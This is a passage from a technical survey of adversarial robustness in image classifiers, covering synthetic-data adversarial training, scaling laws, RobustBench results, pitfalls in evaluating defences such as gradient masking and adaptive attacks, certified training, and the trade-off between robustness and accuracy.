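Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the web images with synthetic ones. Their best generator was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, and it was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Adding a million generated images raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 54.4% to 60.7%. The larger WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.1% with 100 million generated images, compared with 57.1% without any.

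A generator has no information about frogs or trucks beyond the images it learned from, but it can still help a classifier by producing a nearly endless supply of plausible variations, too many to memorise one by one. Even poor images can help. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew samples, which looked like coloured blurs. Training on four parts real images to one part blurs still gained 0.9 points. Mixup is less useful because its images stay too close to the originals. By a standard measure of visual similarity, about 90% of them had a training image as their nearest neighbour.

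*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used nearly the same training program with a newer diffusion model, and reached 70.7% with 50 million synthetic images. It also varied the number of synthetic images while keeping the number of weight updates fixed. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10, where "best" is the version that did best on held-out images.

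| Synthetic images | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

With half a million synthetic images, the decline disappears, which is strong evidence that a lack of data causes much of robust overfitting. Beyond that point, more images add little unless training is also longer. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the final accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Without synthetic images, doubling the length of training made the result slightly worse.

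The quality of the generated images also affects robust accuracy. Researchers measure quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Increasing the generator's steps per image from 5 to 20 lowered the FID from 35.5 to 1.8 and raised robust accuracy from 57.8% to 63.4%.

### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach can go. They trained WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million weights on between 5 and 100 million synthetic images, using generators of different quality, and fitted a formula to the results. Slightly rewritten, their main version is

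$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{e}$$

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more training images shrink the second. The last term doesn't depend on the size of the network or dataset, but better images lower it.

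Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. According to the formula, the best way to use more operations is to increase the network and the dataset at nearly the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same computation, scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, about a point higher than the previous record. Halving a network from its ideal size adds only about 10% to the computation needed for training, which is often worthwhile because the smaller network takes less computation to run.

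The largest network used over 10²¹ operations and 300 million different synthetic images, mixed with real ones at a ratio of seven to one. It reached 73.71%.

Under the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. People scored about the same in a small test. Getting close to that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate as 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors of 2024. The estimate assumes the same kind of network and training, and it extends the fitted curve by nearly nine orders of magnitude, so it is more useful as an argument for finding new methods than as a prediction.

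Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with different sizes, losses and numbers of attack steps, took the best result at each level of computation, and found that AutoAttack accuracy grew as computation to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computation would raise accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to computation.

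By this rule, the 73.71% network would need about 500 million times as much computation to reach 90%, which is close to the 10³⁰ estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because an exponent of 0.015 also rounds to about 0.01 but would lower the multiple to under a million. The rule also sets no upper limit on accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million synthetic images, so they tested larger networks more thoroughly than larger datasets. They found that synthetic data made the choice of loss and weight averaging less important, and network size more important.

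Scale seems to help in a different way for general-purpose vision models, most of which have had no adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 such models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks, which included overlaid geometric patterns, blur and changes of artistic style, did not use the model's gradients or limit the size of the change. On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so these two figures overlap. Careful selection of data mattered more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated dataset, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close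 to matching it but did not. None of these figures is comparable with accuracy under AutoAttack, which searches for the worst small change to each image.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% makes sense if the attack really changes the class of some images. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team, along with GPT-4, classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong. The people got about 64% of these right on average. If they got all the other attacked images right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%.

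The attack explains only part of the missing 9.5%. The participants' accuracy on these images was 25% lower with the attack than without it, which means they also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are hard to identify even when unaltered.

In a stricter count, Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. They called the other 727 images, about 7% of the test set, invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. The rest no longer showed a clear object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%.

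Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network, so the study doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them. It does show that the usual ε of 8/255 is too large for some images when the attack targets a robust network, whose mistakes look more like human ones. Early results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the attacks used in training also produce invalid images, which would teach the network wrong labels.

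### Whether synthetic data biases the test

A network trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images that imitate CIFAR-10 may be especially good at CIFAR-10, so its score may overstate its robustness on other data.

The generators are unlikely to have copied test images, because they were trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Gowal and colleagues also looked for the nearest neighbour of each of 10,000 images from a diffusion model. It was a training image for 29.3%, a test image for 29.2% and another synthetic image for the rest. If the generator had mostly been reproducing its training images, the first figure would be much higher than the second. Web images are more likely to include copies of test images, because CIFAR-10 is a subset of the web-image dataset Tiny Images. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* had to remove such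 copies before training.

Outside data can enter through the generator. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reports that on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%, while one trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. Most of the larger gain therefore seems to come from real photographs outside the training set. Because TinyImageNet is part of ImageNet, those photographs may include some of TinyImageNet's test images.

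A generator imitates the typical framing, backgrounds and image quality of CIFAR-10, which the test images share but other photographs may not. This possible bias is subtler and harder to rule out, because checking for it would require attacking the same networks on newly collected pictures.

### The best results so far

RobustBench gives a consistent record for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table lists some of the main steps.

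| Year | Method | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 from the web | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* | From the web | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
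| 2023 | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Extra data accounts for a large part of the rise. A WideResNet-70-16 went from 57.1% without extra images to 70.7% with 50 million good synthetic ones, although it also trained for ten times as many epochs. Small networks gain less, with a ResNet-18 improving from 50.6% to 58.5% with 100 million images.

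In April 2026, the 73.71% network was still first on RobustBench. An add-on called MeanSparse had raised its AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the add-on lowered the score to 73.10%. A vision transformer that Wu and colleagues described in 2025 was not on the leaderboard but reached 75.0% under AutoAttack, so progress since 2024 has been a little over one point.

Researchers usually use half the CIFAR-10 ε on ImageNet, and synthetic data has helped less there. Gowal and colleagues found that five million generated images raised a ResNet-152's robust accuracy only from 44.4% to 45.3%. Larger gains have come since, and *VanillaBench* (2026) lists ImageNet networks with robust accuracies between 26% and 64%. The best ImageNet result may be higher, because the same paper's CIFAR-10 list also stops at 64%, well below the CIFAR-10 record.

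## Testing whether the trained model is robust

Accuracy under attack can only overstate true robust accuracy, because an attack may miss harmful changes. A proof errs the other way, because it covers every allowed change but may not succeed for every image that is in fact safe:

$$\text{proved accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

Computing the middle term exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard.

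The test attack should also be stronger than the training attack, and preferably different from it, because a network can learn to make the training attack fail without becoming robust to others, as FGSM-trained networks did. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) against reusing the training attack even if it is the strongest known, since it is probably no longer the strongest against a network trained to resist it.

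### The defences that fell in 2018

This caution comes from experience. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks cut the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%. The gradients were unusable for three different reasons, and each needed its own remedy:

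- **Missing or wrong gradients.** Some defences clean up the image with an operation that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker computes the network's output as usual, but on the backward pass replaces that operation with a smooth one that behaves similarly. If the clean-up hardly changes the image, pretending that it does nothing is often good enough. This technique is called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation).
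- **Random gradients.** Other defences alter the image at random before classifying it, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** Some defences run a long optimisation on each image, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up along the way. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

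The two defences that didn't rely on masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of about 8/255. The other, trained partly on attacks made for an earlier network, kept 15% at about half that ε.

### More steps and more restarts

A test usually starts with PGD, run until more steps no longer lower the model's accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking this by doubling the number of steps. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with steps of one brightness level, PGD usually needs fewer than 1,000 steps, and sometimes fewer than 100, though testing one defence took a million. They also recommend at least ten random starts.

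PGD should fool the network at least as often as FGSM. If a single step succeeds more often than a hundred steps do, the longer search is getting stuck, which is a common symptom of gradient masking. Sometimes the cause is poor attack code. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that ranks attack implementations by how close they come to the best known result.

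Even when accuracy stops falling, the attack may have missed stronger perturbations. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on several robust networks, using seven fixed step sizes. The loss tended to level off whatever the step size, but always below the loss their own attack reached.

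### Very large perturbations

If the attacker may change every pixel by the full brightness range, any image can become any other, so accuracy should be zero. Accuracy should also fall steadily as ε, the largest change allowed to each pixel, grows towards that point. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is failing, because no classifier could be that robust.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on voting systems, includes a network that fails this check. One iterative attack left a ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy even with no effective limit on how much it could change the input. A related network showed two symptoms at once, because the iterative attacks did not reduce its accuracy to 0% but the single-step FGSM attack did.

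This check takes little work, and a paper's own results contain the warning surprisingly often. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe a defence that kept its accuracy above zero in published tests on MNIST even at ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit plain grey.

### Attacks that don't use gradients

A tester should next try black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradient. These attacks have less information than gradient attacks, so they should succeed less often. If they succeed more often, the gradient is probably unreliable. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, since averages can hide a group of images on which only the black-box attack succeeds.

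Random noise is the weakest of these attacks. A system that fails on one in a billion random trials has a 99.9% chance of passing a million of them, but a deliberate search might find the failure quickly. If random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the PGD attack is not working properly.

That happened with the MNIST defence above. Random perturbations, repeated a few thousand times, reduced its accuracy to below 50%. The classifier drew random numbers for every prediction, and Tramèr and colleagues found that it misclassified even an unaltered digit 5–10% of the time. An attacker could therefore keep submitting the same picture until the classifier got it wrong. Randomness also disrupts gradient-free attacks, so their failure against a randomised defence is not much evidence of robustness.

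### AutoAttack

These checks leave a lot to the tester's judgement, and in 2020 Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a fixed test with nothing to tune, AutoAttack. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy.** This version of PGD starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then restarts from the best image so far.
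2. **APGD with a different loss**, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake.
4. **Square Attack**, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help.

The different loss in the second attack is there because cross-entropy depends on the scale of the network's scores. Suppose the scores for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first. Multiplying them all by 100 changes no prediction, but the probabilities of the wrong classes become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The gradient is then zero as well, and PGD can't move. Croce and Hein's loss divides one difference between scores by another:

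$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. The loss is positive only when the network is wrong. The targeted version that AutoAttack uses has a slightly different denominator.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The table gives the accuracy of five of the networks on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training are variants of adversarial training. A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. Jacobian regularisation shapes the gradient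 with respect to the image.

| Network | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
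| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |

On the PGD-trained network, accuracies under the three gradient attacks are within half a point of each other, and Square Attack is weaker, as expected. On each of the other networks, at least one attack fails badly. FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-winners network, so accuracy under FAB is the same as clean accuracy, 79.3%.

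The 2017 network trained with plain PGD lost three points and ended up ahead of several methods that had claimed to improve on it. Two of these, feature scattering and the bilateral method, finished well below it, even though they are also called adversarial training.

### Extreme confidence

The scale of the scores can make text classifiers look more robust than they are too, even against attackers who never compute a gradient. Many attacks on text replace one word at a time and keep the replacements that lower the probability of the correct label. Suppose the correct label leads by 2 points, and a new word cuts the lead to 1. With two classes, the probability falls from 88% to 73%, which the attacker can easily see. If the defender multiplies all the scores by ten, it falls from almost 100% to 99.995%. The new word is just as harmful, but an attack that is sensitive to rounding or noise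 may not detect the drop.

Raina and colleagues did this on purpose to an ordinary classifier of film reviews, without retraining it. Its clean accuracy stayed at 89.0%, while its accuracy under a synonym attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3%. Making it extremely unconfident had a smaller effect, raising accuracy under an attack that misspells words from 20.1% to 32.2%. The classifier was no more robust after either change, since it still gave every text the same label as before. Testers can correct for this by letting the attacker rescale the scores before attacking, which Raina and colleagues urge for all tests of text classifiers.

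Image classifiers can also look more robust than they are. Croce and Hein tested a network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* that kept 79.7% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 40.2% under the whole of AutoAttack. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. Croce and colleagues found that most networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness are underconfident, so unusual confidence alone doesn't prove that a network is masking gradients.

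### How RobustBench uses the test

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack and ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has found. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still described it as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The organisers run the test themselves instead of relying on the authors' figures. An entry needs a public paper and the trained weights. The network's gradients must generally not be zero, and it must give the same output every time for the same input and not run an optimisation for each image. These rules exclude the kinds of defence that Athalye and colleagues had broken, for which no standard test is reliable.

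The rules also exclude some honest ideas, but they seem worthwhile because some entries had almost no robustness even with the rules in place. Four published defences have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, about the same as an undefended network. The paper describing one of them had reported 32.3%.

Because the ranking uses the lowest known accuracy, a stronger attack can move a network down after it has been listed. To show where one may be needed, AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Such a drop is the symptom described earlier, in which a gradient-free attack succeeds where gradient attacks fail. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of the k-winners network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one.

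### An attack designed for the defence

AutoAttack is meant as a minimum test. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an attack adapted to the defence. To check whether these attacks were strong enough, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, and they broke all of them using only known techniques. Many researchers had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without considering how their own defence differed.

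Their own procedure is roughly this:

1. Read the paper and the code, and guess which part is stopping the existing attacks.
2. Attack the complete defence if possible, or only the part that matters if it has many.
3. Choose a loss that is a good guide to success, so that a higher loss always means a stronger attack.
4. If the gradient is unusable, approximate it, average it or do without it.
5. Work out why the attack fails, and try again.

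With the k-winners defence, a tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are among the largest. The loss therefore changes in small jumps, and the gradient describes only the stretch between jumps where the image lies. Tramèr and colleagues guessed that the loss still had an overall slope. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image and followed that average for 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with the defence from a claimed 13.1% to 0%. The accuracy of a version that also had adversarial training fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

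A ResNet-18 with adversarial training alone can keep nearly half its accuracy under AutoAttack, so the added defence had destroyed the benefit of the training. The training attack was probably following the same useless gradients, which meant the network was never trained on the images it needed to learn from.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent and much less drastic case. It adds an operation before each activation function of a robust network that has already been trained. If a value is close to its average over the training set, the operation replaces it with that average. With an average of 1.0 and a threshold of 0.1, for example, 0.95 and 1.08 both become 1.0, while 1.3 stays unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information and are mostly useful to an attacker.

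They are also exactly where the operation has a gradient of zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients, but argue that the improvement is real, because it also appeared under black-box attacks and shrank only slightly under an adaptive attack of their own. RobustBench's tailored attack combined APGD with BPDA:

| Base network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, tailored attack |
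|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Both networks end up below where they started, so no evidence remains that the add-on helps. The leaderboard's automatic warning had not flagged either one, presumably because Square Attack is too weak against such robust networks to find what the gradient attacks miss.

Sometimes the tailored attack is very simple. One entry, which adds a block based on a differential equation to an existing robust network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. When tested on adversarial images made by attacking the original network, it scored only 64.20%, again lower than the original network itself.

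No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this last stage can't be automated. It also has no natural end, because a defence that survives has only withstood the attacks people thought of. This is why the long record of plain PGD training matters. Researchers have attacked the same published network since 2017, and its accuracy under attack has barely fallen.

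### Weak spots behind the average

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, so it gives little information about the images that are easiest to attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) plant such cases in the training data. They pick CIFAR-10 training images close to a decision boundary, change each label to the runner-up class, and train the network as usual. Then they search for a small change to each image that makes the network predict the original label.

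With PGD training and 1% of the images relabelled, the search succeeded on 91.10% of the planted images that the network had learned. An ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images.

I would not draw strong conclusions from the size of this gap, because the network had to memorise a planted image's wrong label, and nearby images still look like the original class.

The result suggests that PGD training gives little protection around examples whose labels the network has memorised, and a leaderboard score would not show this.

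### Certified training

Certified training aims for the other side of the inequality, a proved lower bound. The commonest method is interval bound propagation. Instead of one image, the program sends a whole box of images through the network, recording the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. For a layer that computes Wx + b, where each input lies within r of a centre μ, each output lies within

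$$|W|\,r \quad\text{of}\quad W\mu+b$$

where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. At the last layer, the program computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over every other class, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) sets out. If all these bounds are positive, no allowed change can fool the network.

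Interval bounds are valid but loose. Suppose pixel x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and pixel x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. One unit computes x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and another computes x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If the correct class's lead is the first unit minus the second, minus 0.1, it equals 2x₂ − 0.1. The lead is therefore always at least 0.1, and the image is safe. But interval bounds give a minimum lead of 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the proof fails. This happens because the calculation uses x₁ = 0.4 in the first unit and x₁ = 0.6 in the second. In a deep network, the looseness builds up from layer to layer.

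Training must therefore produce a network with tight bounds. The program gives the correct class its lowest possible score and the others their highest, and minimises the cross-entropy of those worst-case scores. It usually starts with a small box. *BernBRS* (2026), for example, begins at a tenth of the intended ε in some runs, and enlarges the box by a quarter after each epoch in which the proof succeeds for at least 80% of a fixed set of images.

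Certified networks are much less accurate. One CIFAR-10 example from 2020 on RobustBench has 32.24% provable accuracy at 8/255 and 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, while the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under attack. Some of that gap may come from size, since the certified network has just five layers.

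On easier problems, a network can be certified without losing accuracy. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, the most robust network that Croce and Hein tested was certified. Its accuracy was 98.38% on clean images and 93.96% under AutoAttack, with a proved robust accuracy of 93.32%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Certified training has improved since 2020, though some of the progress came from better settings. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the main methods with careful tuning, and almost all of them beat their published results, while the advantage of the newer methods shrank considerably. Certified accuracy can also be much higher when the perturbation set is smaller. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 78.1% at an ℓ2 limit of ε = 0.141. An attacker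 who spreads the change evenly can alter each pixel value by only about 0.65 brightness levels under that limit, so the figure isn't comparable with results at 8/255.

A certificate is also limited to one image and one perturbation set. Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs for a set of test images guarantee nothing about any other image. Anyone who needs guarantees once the model is in use has to compute the bounds again for every new input and decide what to do when the proof fails.

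## What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Certified networks lose the most accuracy on unaltered images, but ordinary adversarial training lowers it too. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same CIFAR-10 network against PGD attacks of different sizes. Without adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 92.2%. The table gives accuracies as percentages, with robust accuracy measured at the ε used in training.

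| ε | Clean, whole batch attacked | Robust, whole batch attacked | Clean, half attacked | Robust, half attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6 | 69.9 | 90.1 | 69.1 |
| 4/255 | 86.5 | 57.8 | 88.3 | 55.6 |
| 8/255 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 84.7 | 37.6 |

The loss of clean accuracy grows with ε. At ε = 8/255, leaving half of each batch unattacked raises clean accuracy by about five points but lowers robust accuracy by more than four.

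Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a robust model. It may instead come from a shortage of data or a badly chosen objective, in which case better training could remove it.

### The argument that the cost is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues describe a simple classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each with mean 0.03y and variance 1.

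A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is much more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves the average to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The adversary can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

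Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help. When the strong feature and the average disagree on an unaltered example, the strong feature is almost always the one that is wrong, so the classifier should trust the average. This happens 5% of the time. Under attack they disagree 95% of the time, and then the average is the one that is wrong. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, because the attacked features look exactly like ordinary features from the other class. If it trusts the average in a share q of disagreements, then, ignoring the rare cases where the unaltered average is wrong,

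$$\text{clean accuracy}=0.95+0.05\,q,\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=0.95\,(1-q)$$

For 99% clean accuracy, q must be 0.8, which leaves 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is 76%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can have higher robust accuracy at these levels of clean accuracy. More training data would not raise these limits, because they follow from the data distribution.

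The proof is sound, but it applies to an invented distribution. It explains the drop in accuracy on photographs only if photographs also contain features that predict the label well and that a small change to the image can reverse.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they do. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary picks the worst allowed change to each image:

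$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Useful features that fail this test are called "non-robust". Ordinary training does not penalise a model for using them, since it rewards any feature that predicts the label.

Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn from fragile features alone:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
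2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. It still looks like a dog to a person.
3. Label the altered image "cat".
4. Train a new network on a whole dataset made this way, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, nearly all the training labels look wrong. Ilyas and colleagues chose each image's new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog a cat. The fixed rule is a harder test because a network that learned to call dog shapes "cat" would get the test images wrong.

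On CIFAR-10, the new network classified 63.3% of test images correctly with random classes and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. The small changes must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify real photographs.

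They also ran roughly the reverse experiment, starting from an unrelated image and adjusting its pixels until a robust network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original training image. A network trained on the resulting images in the ordinary way, without attacks, had considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary network's responses to make the images instead, the trained network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method.

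One criticism is that an altered image might contain faint traces of visible features from its new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random version. Leakage can't easily explain the result with the fixed rule, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

Some adversarial examples don't use fragile features at all. Preetum Nakkiran constructed attacks that did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. The distinction matters for ordinary accuracy because giving up a predictive feature might remove useful information, while fixing a blind spot need not.

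*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. If they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, which is a stricter standard than predicting one set of labels.

The experiments are good evidence that fragile features exist and that ordinary networks can use them. They don't show that a robust classifier must be less accurate, since the robust features might be enough on their own. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a distribution where ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists.

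### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that such a classifier exists for standard image datasets too. If images of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, an adversary can't move two of them to the same point. The team measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test image to the nearest training image of a different class, with pixel values between 0 and 1. As a control, they repeated the measurement with random labels.

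| Dataset | 2ε | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.812 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.220 | 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.110 | 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

When the images are labelled correctly, every distance between classes is well above 2ε. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are this far apart. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an image that moves by less than r stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other class.

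Constructing this classifier requires every possible image of each class, which no training set can provide. Separation means that a robust classifier can fit a given set of images, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier can learn to classify others. In the random-label column, for example, CIFAR-10 images are still more than 2ε apart, yet no classifier could predict random labels for new images.

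For the same reason, the measurements don't refute Tsipras and colleagues. Yang and colleagues object that the classes in that model overlap, because its noise has no upper limit. But in a sample of 50,000 examples from the model, with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair from opposite classes would typically be about 4 apart, while 2ε is 0.12. The sample would pass the separation test, even though the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent in the distribution.

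Yang and colleagues also trained networks that had at least 99.9% accuracy on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, both with and without an attack. The training used the test images, so the result shows only that standard architectures can represent such a classifier.

A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy on its training images and 83.5% on test images, a gap of about 16 points, compared with about six for an ordinary network. Under attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy was 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images. The network was both accurate and robust on the images it had trained on, but much of this didn't carry over to new ones.

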